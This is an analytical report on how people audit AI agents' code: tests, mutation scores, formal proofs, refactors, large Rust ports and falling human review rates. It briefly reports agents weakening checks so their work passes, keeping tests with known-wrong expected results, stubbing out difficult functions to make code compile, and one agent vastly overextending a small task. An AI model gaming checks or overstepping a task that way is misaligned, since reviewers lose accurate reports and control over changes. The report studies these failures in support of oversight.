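Researchers usually measure the strength of tests by inserting faults into a program. They make many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign, and run the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of these faults that the tests detect.

The shop's correct discount function has two tests, one for a £50 order and one for a £200 order. The table shows the price the function returns after each inserted fault.

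| Inserted fault | £50 order (test expects £50) | £200 order (test expects £180) | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Greater than or equal to" becomes "greater than" | £50 | £180 | No |
| The £100 threshold becomes £0 | £45 | £180 | Yes |
| Minus becomes plus | £50 | £220 | Yes |
| A tenth off becomes an eleventh off | £50 | £181.82 | Yes |

The tests run every line, so coverage is 100%, but they detect three of the four faults, so the mutation score is 75%. Adding a third test, which checks that the code returns £90 for an order of exactly £100, raises the mutation score to 100%.

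A wrong program can still get a perfect mutation score. If the agent's code says "greater than" and its third test expects £100 for a £100 order, the tests again detect all four faults. But one of those "faults" changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", which is the correction the shop needs. The score measures whether tests detect changes to the program's behaviour, so it can't show whether the original behaviour was correct.

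### Agents' tests compared with people's

Agents do well by that measure. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) removed the tests from 240 open-source projects of up to 10,000 lines and had Claude Code, Codex and Cursor write new ones. On average, the agents' tests detected more inserted faults than the originals. The lead shrank as projects grew, and on the largest ones Codex's tests only matched the originals. Part of the advantage came from the number of tests. Claude Code typically wrote more than seven times as many as people had, and each covered about 2 lines of code, compared with 8.5 for a human test. Anyone who wants to know what the tests check therefore has much more to read.

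Pasternak and colleagues also examined the records of 675 Codex runs. In 11.1% of them, the agent kept a test with a bad expected result, sometimes after recognising that the behaviour the test recorded was an error. In 55.7%, the agent showed no sign of having measured which code its tests left out.

Claude's individual tests also compare well with human-written ones. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026) took tests from a program that Claude wrote and from Django and Pandas, whose tests are mostly written by people. It undid the code change that had come with each test and ran the test again. A test should fail when its change is undone, and 96.6% of Claude's tests did, compared with 97.7% of Django's and 95.4% of those from Pandas. This is good evidence that Claude's tests will catch somebody undoing a change by accident, but it doesn't show that the change was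 right.

Agents do worse when they have to work from a description alone. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) evaluated six agents on writing complete test suites for 165 applications from detailed specifications, without seeing the code. For the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, 96.1% of the tests passed on the correct program, but they detected only 55.5% of the inserted faults. Four of the six agents detected less than 40%. In one case, the specification let a command take several files and the inserted fault made it ignore the second, which one agent's test missed because it tried only a single file. The benchmark is demanding, since most of its faults cause just one test in the reference suite to fail, and newer models may score higher. Even so, a reviewer who sees hundreds of valid tests pass could easily overestimate what they rule out.

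Some tests pass because they skip the difficult part. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a pretend payment provider that always replies "paid". Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but the results are reliable only if the mock behaves like the real component. The shop's pretend provider never loses a reply, so no test that uses it will reveal that a customer can pay twice. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those made by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. The study did not assess whether each mock was necessary, so the difference suggests overuse but doesn't prove it. Reviewers can at least search for mocks quickly, because their names usually include "mock" or "fake".

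### Types and proofs

Tests try a sample of inputs, while a type can exclude a whole class of mistakes, because the compiler, the program that translates the code for the machine, rejects code that breaks it. If the shop defines a type called Pence that holds only whole numbers, and the discount function accepts nothing else, an agent that passes in 99.99 gets an error before the program runs. The auditor can then read the one place where the shop turns outside data into Pence and stop looking for decimals everywhere else. OpenAI's team similarly requires Codex to check the form of data where it enters the program. But the Pence type doesn't check whether the discount starts at £100.

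Some languages, such as Rust, have stronger guarantees built in. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory, and a running Rust program stops if it tries to read past the end of a block of memory, which is the error behind Heartbleed. Runtime Verification, a company that checks software mathematically, proved that on every input a Rust parser for the Linux kernel either returns normally, fails in a controlled way or runs forever. An auditor can therefore skip looking for memory faults in the parser, but still has to check that it gives the right answer.

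To prove more than safety, someone must write a formal specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. A proof checker such as Lean then confirms every step of a proof that the code meets the specification for all inputs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) uses "vericoding" to mean having AI write code together with such a proof. This can leave the auditor with much less to check. A fast sorting program may be long and intricate, but its specification only has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, in sorted order.

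The discount rule is less promising, because a complete specification would be about as long as the function. *A benchmark for vericoding* notes that some specifications simply repeat the algorithm, and an agent could then make the "greater than" mistake in both the specification and the code. A looser statement, such as "no customer pays more than the order total", is easier to read, but a program that charged every customer nothing would satisfy it. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited specifications that Claude had written in Lean and found mostly this kind of fault, where the specification misstated what the author meant or left part of it out.

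Proofs used to take too much work for ordinary software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took eleven person-years, according to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026). AI agents have since produced proofs for lean-zip, a program that compresses files. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing lean-zip with generated inputs. The tests found two bugs in 105 million runs, both outside the code that the proofs covered, as sambowne and Spindler (2026) report in *Formally Verified Code*. One came from a missing specification, and the other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs.

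The proof checker is also software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, since fixed, that made it accept a bogus short proof of the theorem. Anthropic's genuine proof has 13 million lines, so people depend on the checker to verify it. In a presentation, the Lean project (2026) acknowledges a similar dependence in SampCert, a privacy library that Amazon uses. More than 12,000 lines of proof support SampCert, but its users must still trust the separate program that converts the proved code into the version Amazon runs.

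### Auditing the checks

The main objection to relying on these checks is that agents often write them too. Codex wrote OpenAI's linters, and Red Hat's team wrote its lint rules and tests with AI help. Developers and researchers have also seen agents weaken a check so that their own work would pass. People therefore have to audit the checks, and some checks are much easier to audit than others.

Red Hat's four lint rules are a few hundred lines long and govern a migration that touched more than 5,000 files. A person can read the rules in a morning, but the same migration produced 60,000 lines of tests, which would take 120 hours to read at 500 lines an hour. With linters and types, an auditor can therefore read something much shorter than the code they check. A test suite can be as long as the program it tests, so a reader may have to settle for checking only the expected results in tests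 of code that handles money or passwords.

An auditor can also test a check by adding a forbidden import on purpose and seeing whether the linter flags it. This takes a minute and applies the idea behind the mutation score to the linter itself. Someone other than the check's author should run the test. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes agents building proved checkers, reports that independent review with concrete counterexamples found errors in specifications and trusted code that the agents' own tests had missed. No person had read the parsers those checkers rely on.

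When time is short, changes to existing checks deserve attention before new checks, because editing or deleting a test may remove a safeguard, while adding one leaves the old tests in force. There may be fewer such changes in agents' work. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. Among pull requests of similar size in the same repository, those involving an agent were more likely to add tests and less likely to modify or delete them.

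Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst with tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. If a shop raised its threshold from £100 to £150, the tests for £50 and £200 would still pass, and nothing in the diff would show the reviewer that the new threshold had no test.

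## Refactors and rewrites carried out by agents

Tests matter more when an agent restructures working code. A refactoring diff can run to thousands of lines that shouldn't change anything for users, so reviewers are tempted to skim it. Refactoring also makes the audit trail harder to follow. If an agent moves the shop's discount rule from one file to another, Git's blame command will normally attribute every moved line to the agent's commit. Anyone who wants to know why the discount starts at £100 then has to search earlier commits. Git has an option that traces lines moved between files, but it can't match lines the agent also rewrote.

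### What agents change when they refactor

In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 14,998 commits from 12,256 pull requests that agents made to 1,613 open-source Java projects. A detection program found 51,412 refactorings in these commits, such as renaming a variable or moving a class to another folder. Codex made 89.3% of the commits, so the results mostly describe an early version of one agent.

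Agents did similar kinds of refactoring to people. Of the agents' refactorings, 52.4% changed only how a piece of code appears to the rest of the program, such as a function's name, compared with 54.9% in an earlier study of people. Another 27.6% stayed inside a function, compared with 24.4%. Agents renamed variables more than twice as often as people did. Their purposes differed more. Agents aimed to improve maintainability in general in 52.5% of their refactoring commits, compared with 11.7% in a study at Microsoft, and to remove duplicated code in only 1.1%, compared with 13.7%.

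The measured gains in quality were small. Refactorings that changed both a function's signature and its body shortened the affected class by a median of about 15 lines, though some of those lines may have moved to new classes. The median change in the number of code smells was zero. Horikawa and colleagues did not test whether the refactored code still behaved the same.

For an auditor, the more worrying result is that 36.6% of the refactorings were in commits whose messages did not mention refactoring. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers counted words such as "add" and "fix" as mentions. A reviewer checking a bug fix may therefore have to find it among a dozen renamed identifiers.

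People also refactor code when that isn't the main task, and apparently do so more often than agents. In *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at solutions to 128 Java issues, none of which were mainly requests for refactoring. They found refactoring in 21.43% of agents' patches and 36.72% of people's, though the agents ran on models that are now old. But agents can go much further than a person would. In one project outside that sample, an agent given an issue about removing three unused lines produced 16,881 lines of changes in 89 files.

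Projects also accept refactorings that trigger warnings from automatic tools. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects merged 322 of 438 AI-generated refactoring pull requests. Of the merged pull requests, 129 introduced new linter warnings and 27 introduced new security scanner warnings. Some of the warnings may have been false alarms.

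Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, searched Python pull requests for changes that could break other code, such as deleting a function that another program calls. Across all kinds of task, 3.45% of the file changes by agents contained one, against 7.40% of those by people. In refactoring, however, the rate was higher for agents, at 6.72% against 4.36%. Some of the deleted functions may have been unused, so these are potential faults. The rates are evidence of how many errors agents introduce (p in the formula for escaped errors), but they don't show how many a reviewer would catch.

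### A 400-line move that changes one condition

Suppose the shop's checkout file has grown too long, and an agent moves 400 lines of pricing code into a new file. Somewhere in the middle, one symbol changes:

```
  Checkout.java, line 212
-     if (orderTotal >= 10000) {

  Pricing.java, line 137
+     if (orderTotal > 10000) {
```

An order of exactly £100 no longer gets the discount. The two lines are easy to compare here, but in the real diff they are at least 400 lines apart. The diff marks 400 lines as removed and 400 as added, and 399 of the added lines are identical to removed ones. Reading only the new file doesn't help much, because "greater than" looks sensible by itself. If the agent had moved the whole file instead of part of it, Git would normally have recognised the file under its new name and shown only the changed line.

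Better review tools can help. *RAID* (Brito and Valente, 2021) describes one that recognises moved functions and shows the old and new versions side by side with the differences highlighted. Eight professional developers used it for three months, and the median number of lines to review for moved code fell from 14.5 to 2. The study did not count the faults they found. Such tools recognise only some changes. In *How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?* (2025), a standard detector could account for at most 34% of the changes in code that behaved the same before and after.

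A simpler remedy is to put the move and the edit in separate commits. The first commit moves the 400 lines without altering them, and a program can confirm that the removed and added text is the same. The second commit changes the condition, and the reviewer reads its two-line diff and asks why the discount changed.

This works even if the agent altered the condition by accident. A model often moves code by writing it out again, so it can introduce a mistake without intending to edit. The agent would then make no second commit, but the removed and added text in the first commit would not match.

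Reviewers had asked for this separation before agents arrived. In *Refactoring Practices in the Context of Modern Code Review* (2021), a study at Xerox, one reviewer complained about refactoring mixed with bug fixes. Horikawa and colleagues suggest using the context file to tell agents to avoid unrequested refactoring and to put any cleanup in its own commit or pull request. A separate pull request is safer for later auditors, because many teams combine all the commits in a pull request when they merge it, which would mix the cleanup with the requested change again in the project's history.

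Before the agent changes the code, the team can also write characterisation tests, which record what the old code does. Here the tests record the price the old code returns for each of four orders, and the team runs them again after the move.

| Order | Old code | Moved code | Test passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50.00 | £50.00 | £50.00 | Yes |
| £99.99 | £99.99 | £99.99 | Yes |
| £100.00 | £90.00 | £100.00 | No |
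| £200.00 | £180.00 | £180.00 | Yes |

Only one of the four orders exposes the change, so somebody has to think of testing at the threshold. The tests also have to be written before the move, since an agent writing them afterwards might well record £100 as the correct price. If the old code already contained the mistake, the tests would preserve it, but that is acceptable in a refactoring because the shop can correct the mistake in a separate change that everyone can see.

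### Comparing the output of two versions

A team can keep both the old and new versions of the code, run them on the same inputs and flag every difference in output. Nobody has to know the right answers in advance, so the team can test an enormous number of inputs instead of recording expected results for a few. The auditor reads only the flagged cases.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, tested small Python programs that six models had simplified or made faster. They ran the old and new versions of each on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Of 3,538 refactorings, 933 (26%) gave a different output from the original at least once. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. The programs' existing tests passed on 202 of the 933, so about 6% of all refactorings changed the program's behaviour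 without failing a test.

These models are old, and Claude Code's low break rates in CodeScene's experiment suggest that current agents change behaviour less often. The share of faults that the tests missed is probably the more lasting result. It hardly varied with the number of tests. The tests missed between a fifth and a quarter of the programs whose behaviour had changed, both in a set with about 8 tests per program and in one with about 21.

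Comparison can miss a difference that no input triggers. Suppose the shop tries both versions of its pricing code on 2,000 random order totals from 1p to £500. There are 50,000 possible totals and the versions disagree on one of them, so the chance of finding it is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)<sup>2,000</sup> ≈ 4%

A 95% chance of testing exactly £100 would take about 150,000 random totals. The shop could instead test all 50,000 possible totals, but a function with several inputs soon has too many combinations for that. Replaying last year's orders would probably work better than random totals, since real customers spend exactly £100. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that one difference disproves equivalence, while finding none in a limited run is much weaker evidence for it.

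Comparing the results of the old and new code also can't find a fault that both versions share. If the old code wrongly charged £100 for a £100 order and the new code does the same, their results will match. The comparison also covers only what someone records, so it can miss that one version takes ten times as long or slowly uses up the computer's memory while returning the same price. Code that acts on the world is harder still to compare, because running both versions of the payment code would charge the customer twice. The shop would have to use a pretend payment provider, which has all the limits of a mock.

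### Two large ports to Rust

Two open-source projects have described how agents translated large amounts of their code into Rust. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026), by the founder of the Ladybird web browser, describes porting part of the browser's JavaScript engine. The second project, Bun, is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator, describes porting the whole project. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so the company has an interest in the story.

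| | Ladybird | Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Old language | C++ | Zig |
| Size | About 25,000 lines of Rust | 535,496 lines of Zig, replaced in a diff that added just over a million lines |
| Time | About two weeks | 11 days |
| Direction | Hundreds of small prompts to Claude Code and Codex | About 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude at once |
| Main check | Identical output from the old and new code | The existing test suite, with over a million assertions on each platform |
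| Regressions reported | None | 19, all since fixed |

Ladybird's port was unusually well suited to comparing the old and new code. The code that Kling ported translates JavaScript into bytecode, the instructions that the engine runs. The same JavaScript should produce the same bytecode, so Kling could require the C++ and Rust versions to match byte for byte. They matched on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard tests for JavaScript engines, and on 12,461 of the project's own. Kling also browsed the web while running both versions and compared their output on every script they processed. Five days after Kling's account, Ladybird (2026) announced that the Rust version was on by default. Users can still switch back to C++ or run both and compare.

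Kling decided what to port, in what order and what the Rust should look like, and had different models search the result for mistakes. It is unclear from the account how much of the Rust a person read. The code reportedly looks translated from C++ because Kling made it imitate the old code closely enough to produce identical bytecode. The resemblance should help a reviewer who knows the C++, but it makes the Rust awkward. Kling plans to simplify the Rust once the project is ready to retire the C++ version. Reviewers will then lose their original reference, so the team would do well to keep the translated Rust for comparison during the cleanup.

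Bun is about twenty times larger and does much more than turn text into bytecode. Its tests were in TypeScript, so they could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. Sumner reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any of them. For each change, one copy of Claude wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults in it.

Sumner read the agents' guide to translating Zig, watched the workflows, checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, and read "a lot of the code" beside the original. At 500 lines an hour, reading all million lines would take about 2,000 hours, and 11 days is only 264 hours, so most of the new code went into the project without a person having read it. Sumner mostly audited the process that produced the code, and caught at least one serious problem that way. Agents told to make the code compile had begun replacing difficult functions with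 empty stand-ins.

Most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig's `assert` checks that a condition is true and always runs the code inside its brackets. Rust's `debug_assert!` looks equivalent, but the compiler removes it and the code inside its brackets from the release build, which is the version users get. In one case, the removed code added a file to a list that the development server needed to update web pages, so the fault appeared only in release builds. Reading the two versions side by side would have been little help because the lines matched. Running both versions and comparing their behavior would have found the fault only if the comparison had used the release build and exercised that feature.

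Bun's Zig code for storing file names also had an off-by-one error in a position count, and the Rust port copied it. The port also left a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code had used at least 2,048, which lowered the limit on file names from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects reached the lower limit and triggered the old error. Rust stopped the program, while Zig's fastest builds would have written past the end of a block of memory.

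In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough to check a million new lines. Kelley created Zig and has a long-running dispute with Sumner, but the objection is a good one. The tests could detect only changes in behaviour that somebody had thought to test, and they missed 19 regressions. But Sumner wasn't relying on the tests alone. Many of Bun's old bugs were either misuses of memory, which Rust's compiler mostly rejects, or failures to release it, which are rarer in Rust because it releases most memory automatically. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler's guarantees are weaker, but an auditor can at least search for that word.

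Outside users have confirmed some of the improvement. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, reported the results of running the same script on both versions. This was also an audit by comparison, but here a difference was the desired result. The old version passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 repetitions, while the new one peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096.

The Rust version of Bun now has many users. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun. Bun 1.4 then made the rewrite the standard version, and Bun 1.4.1 fixed another 202 issues. That total alone doesn't distinguish issues introduced by the port from older ones.

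### What a rewrite throws away

In *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, the developer Oren Eini argues against letting agents rewrite code freely. Eini points out that existing code, even if an AI wrote it, has since been reviewed, tested, corrected and used in production. A team that accepts a rewrite replaces it with code that does the same job but has been through none of this, and must repeat the effort. Eini also thinks that the weeks of guidance behind the old code are worth more than the code itself, and that a rewrite loses them.

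Suppose the shop's payment code has handled 300,000 orders without a fault. If one order in 100,000 went wrong, the chance of such a clean record would be only about 5% (0.99999<sup>300,000</sup>). The shop can therefore be fairly confident that the true fault rate is lower, provided somebody would have noticed a fault and future orders resemble past ones. A rewritten version has no such record. Replaying the old orders through both versions would recover much of that assurance, but only for results the comparison covers.

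Eini's other argument rests on Hyrum's Law, which holds that once software has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever its documentation promises. In Bun's port, for example, the Zig code ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text files, but the Rust code treated it as an error and crashed. Probably nobody had written a specification for that case, and the team went back to ignoring the byte.

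The evidence from these ports is mixed. Bun's 19 regressions support Eini's view, since they got through an exceptionally large test suite. But Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the first Rust version fixes, so many faults had survived years of production use. These counts are inconclusive because they omit undiscovered faults, and some of the 128 fixes may have had little to do with Rust. Ladybird's clean result suggests that a rewrite can keep most of the old version's assurance when that version remains available for exact comparison. Both accounts come from the people who led the work, and projects that abandon a rewrite have less reason to publish an account of it.

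Continuous cleanup, which OpenAI's team practises, is meant to stop agents from spreading the bad patterns already in the code. A person can read a 20-line cleanup properly, and the team can undo it without losing anything else if it causes trouble. Eini, who recommended that agents keep each change small, would probably accept much of this. But the risks add up over many cleanups. If each had a 0.5% chance of changing the program's behaviour unnoticed, 200 cleanups would introduce one such fault on average.

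There is little evidence that agents' cleanups deliver the promised benefit. Horikawa and colleagues found no change in the number of code smells in the typical commit, although their measures would not detect clearer or more consistent names. They cite two earlier studies of refactoring by people. One found that only large, systematic efforts measurably improved quality, and the other found that a dedicated effort on Windows 7 was followed by fewer faults after release. Horikawa and colleagues call for research that follows agents' refactorings over time and counts later defects.

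Frequent cleanup adds commits that make it harder to trace why a line was written as it was. Git lets a team list commits for the blame command to skip, so someone checking a discount rule sees the commit that set the threshold instead of a later one that tidied the spacing. This is safe only if the listed commits contain nothing but cleanup. If one of them also changed "greater than or equal to" to "greater than", the blame command would skip the commit that caused the fault and point to an earlier one.

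## How much agent-written code people still read

Readable code and a clean history help an audit only if somebody reads them. When agents produce more changes than reviewers have time for, some go unread, which lowers r, the share of changes that people read, in the formula for escaped errors. GitHub records who approved each pull request and what they wrote, so researchers can estimate r far more easily than they can measure how well reviewers understood the code.

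### A company told to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized company that makes customer support software for businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set the engineers a goal of doubling merged pull requests per person within twelve months by using AI. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. It gave the researchers its records but took no part in the analysis. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

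He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person first used an AI tool, because early adopters were already far more productive than everyone else. They also adjusted for the change in output among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. Suppose one developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting Claude Code, while coworkers without AI go from 20 to 22. The coworkers' 10% rise must have another cause, so the estimated effect of AI is a rise of about 36% (1.5 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.36).

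By this method, AI had raised output per developer by a factor of about 1.5 by April 2026. Actual output rose more, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month, and the study cannot determine how much of the additional increase came from AI. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

The number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many (3.1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 2.1). The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. If average length grew in proportion to the median, each reviewer had about three and a half times as many changed lines to review as before.

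The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written reviewer comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The table below gives approximate counts by applying those percentages to every 100 pull requests before the change and the corresponding 310 after it.

| What people did | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
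| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold, to 99, while the share that a person did review fell from 89% to 68%. The share of all pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, so at least half of those 99 were reviewed by an AI tool.

### Approvals without a comment

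The median reviewer at the company commented in about three reviews a month throughout the study, while their silent approvals (approvals without any comment) roughly doubled. Nearly all of the added reviews were therefore approvals that leave no record of what the reviewer looked at.

Reviewers may still have read the code they approved without comment. GitHub's record looks the same whether a reviewer studied the diff for half an hour and found nothing wrong or clicked "approve" without scrolling down. Silent approvals were also common before the agents arrived, at about half of all pull requests. If reviewers read every change they approved, r fell from 89% to 68%, but if they read only the ones they commented on, it fell from 39% to 21%. The true figures are probably somewhere in between, and an auditor a year later has no way to narrow the range. A single sentence from the reviewer,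 such as "checked that an order of exactly £100 gets the discount", would at least show which case they had thought about.

Reviewers did not seem to scrutinize code less because an AI had written it. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label were as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to the merge. This is a correlation, since the label may go to harder tasks, but it suggests that reviewers struggled with the number of changes rather than holding AI code to a lower standard.

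### What a flat revert rate can mean

With less human review, one might expect the company to have undone more of its changes. It didn't. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier one fell slightly over the period, and a developer's own share did not rise after that person adopted AI. (The number of reverts per developer did rise, by about 1.4 times, but the number of pull requests rose by 1.8 times.)

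One reading is that the missing human reviews did little harm because something else caught the errors. AI reviewers covered most changes by the end, the tests still ran, and the models themselves were improving. The other reading is that more errors got through and nobody has noticed them yet. The revert rate cannot distinguish the two, because a team reverts a change only after someone has found the fault:

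revert rate = share of changes with an escaped error × share of those errors that people notice × share that the team undoes instead of repairing

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 changes at the online shop contain an error that reaches customers. The team notices and reverts half of them, so the revert rate is 1%. A year later, 40 of every 1,000 changes contain such an error, but the team reads less of its code and notices and reverts only a quarter of them. The revert rate is still 1%, but the number of undiscovered errors per 1,000 changes has risen from 10 to 30.

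There is a little evidence both for and against a drop in quality. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature, which counts against a wave of quick repairs. But bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. That seems right, but a slower decline may not have shown up yet. The share of AI-authored pull requests climbed fastest after November 2025, so much of that code was less than six months old when the study ended, and a missing check like the one behind Heartbleed can stay hidden for years.

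The extra output also went mostly into newer repositories. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so it isn't clear whether age or technology made the difference. This matters for auditing because output is growing fastest in code that has had the least time in production for faults to appear. A company-wide revert rate could hide a rise in reverts in those repositories.

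To find out which reading applies to it, a team could have experienced engineers review 200 randomly chosen, silently approved changes from scratch. If the engineers found no errors, the team could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of such changes contained an error those engineers could spot (0.985<sup>200</sup> ≈ 5%). The review would take someone a few days, and the team would learn more from it than from another year of revert rates.

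### Review rates in open-source AI projects

One company with unlimited AI budgets may not be typical. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured code review in 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. A pull request counted as reviewed if someone other than its author gave it a formal review within eight weeks. The researchers use these measurements to support their proposal that auditors should question developers about their own code, so they had some interest in finding a decline.

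| Type of pull request | Early 2024 | October 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of AI use | About 80% reviewed | About 80% |
| Signs of AI use | None detected | Typically 8.1 points lower |
| From accounts that submit in bulk | About 50% | Fell below 30% |

Only 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use by the end. Many developers who use AI leave no trace of it, so the rest include some AI-written code too.

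The 8.1-point gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the results so that each contributor counted equally. In an invented example of how this can happen, nine developers each submit 10 AI-written pull requests, and teammates review 8 of each developer's 10. A tenth developer submits 100, and teammates review 64. Teammates have then reviewed 136 of the 190 pull requests, or 72%, compared with 80% for other code. But if each developer counts equally, the average is 78%, close to the rate for other code. The typical developer's AI-written code gets about as much review as other code, and a few prolific developers lower the overall rate.

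This agrees with the comparison by author inside the single company. In both cases, reviewers treated AI-written changes much like any others, and coverage was lower where changes came in bulk. The unweighted figure still matters more to an auditor, because a fault in an unread change does the same damage whoever submitted it.

Human review rates are lowest for what Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, accounts that use automation to submit large numbers of pull requests. The researchers counted any account with at least 300 merged pull requests in a quarter and found 42. In a fixed set of repositories that stayed active throughout, the rate for these accounts fell less, to a median of 40%. The definition depends only on volume, not evidence of AI, and people already skipped about half of these accounts' pull requests in 2024, so agents did not create the problem, but they may spread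 it. At the reported later pace of OpenAI's agent-built repository, 70 pull requests per engineer per week, every engineer on that team would merge about 900 a quarter, three times the threshold for a fleet operator.

Reviewers also left fewer inline comments per 1,000 changed lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Bodkin and colleagues say this suggests reduced attention. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the rate also falls when people write the same number of comments on more code. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code than in 2024. If the amount of code grew to 2.8 times its earlier level while comments per line halved, the total number of comments would rise by about 40%. Reviewers may therefore be doing more work than before while covering a smaller share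 of the code.

The burden of review falls unevenly across developers. He et al. cite an earlier study in which the added output from AI left a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers to handle maintenance, and another in which developers described reviewing "an endless stream of AI slop". Users can have an agent write code for parts of a project they have never seen, but reviewing that code well requires knowing those parts.

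### Anthropic's replacement for Git

At Anthropic, the volume of changes became too much for Git. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged around 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, reproduces the company's chart, which peaks at 30,401 on 9 September. Between late May and mid-July, the company switched from pull requests to change requests in its own review tool, Antique, and a change request may not be the same size as a pull request. But most of the growth came after the switch, since the weekday count in mid-July was still between 6,000 and 8,000.

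If each of the 30,000 changes merged a day were 61 lines long, the median at the company that He and colleagues studied, reading one day's changes at 500 lines an hour would take about 460 people a full working day. The merge count doesn't show how many of the changes anybody read, but Bodkin and colleagues quote remarks from inside the industry that suggest people read few of them. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a process at Anthropic in which people step in only for exceptions.

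Git gives everyone who clones a repository a complete copy that works offline. *Anthropic's Scion* (Newman, 2026) quotes Anthropic on why this stopped working there. A compressed copy of its files is over 25 GB, the main branch's history adds almost 100 GB, and automatic checks alone fetch the code about 25 million times a day. Fetching 25 GB each time would move more than 600 million GB daily. Anthropic relied for a while on several hundred internal mirrors. Then a team of seven built a replacement called Scion, along with Antique, and moved the company over in five months.

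According to TechSpot's *Anthropic ditched Git for its own version control system* (2026), Scion creates commits, merges them and looks up a file's history on the server, while Git does this on the developer's computer. With Scion, the developer's machine tracks local edits, manages the files in use and holds a small cache.

Those history queries include blame, which auditors rely on to see who last edited a given line. Scion stores each change as a list of the files it altered, with pointers to their new contents, and that list can't quickly answer a blame query. *Anthropic's Scion is heavily inspired by Mononoke* (sunshowers, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the company explains that the server therefore builds separate indexes, computing each new entry from the entry for the change before it. Suppose the entry for the shop's discount file credits line 12 to change 500, and change 730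 edits that line. The server copies the old entry and changes only line 12, replacing 500 with 730. A later blame query can then use the index instead of searching through 230 changes.

This should make an audit faster. Anthropic has also added indexes for finding copied code and for searching by file path. The copied-code index could help trace lines that an agent moved while refactoring.

The drawback of Scion is that the auditor depends on the company's server. With a full Git clone, an outside auditor can take the whole history away and query it with a free tool that the company doesn't control. With Scion, the auditor needs a connection and permission, and has to trust that the indexes are right. The server derives all the indexes from the stored changes, so an auditor could check them, but only with access to those changes and a program to rebuild the indexes independently. This hardly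 matters to an internal engineer tracing a bug, but it would matter a good deal to a regulator, or to anyone investigating an incident in which the company's own systems were also under investigation.

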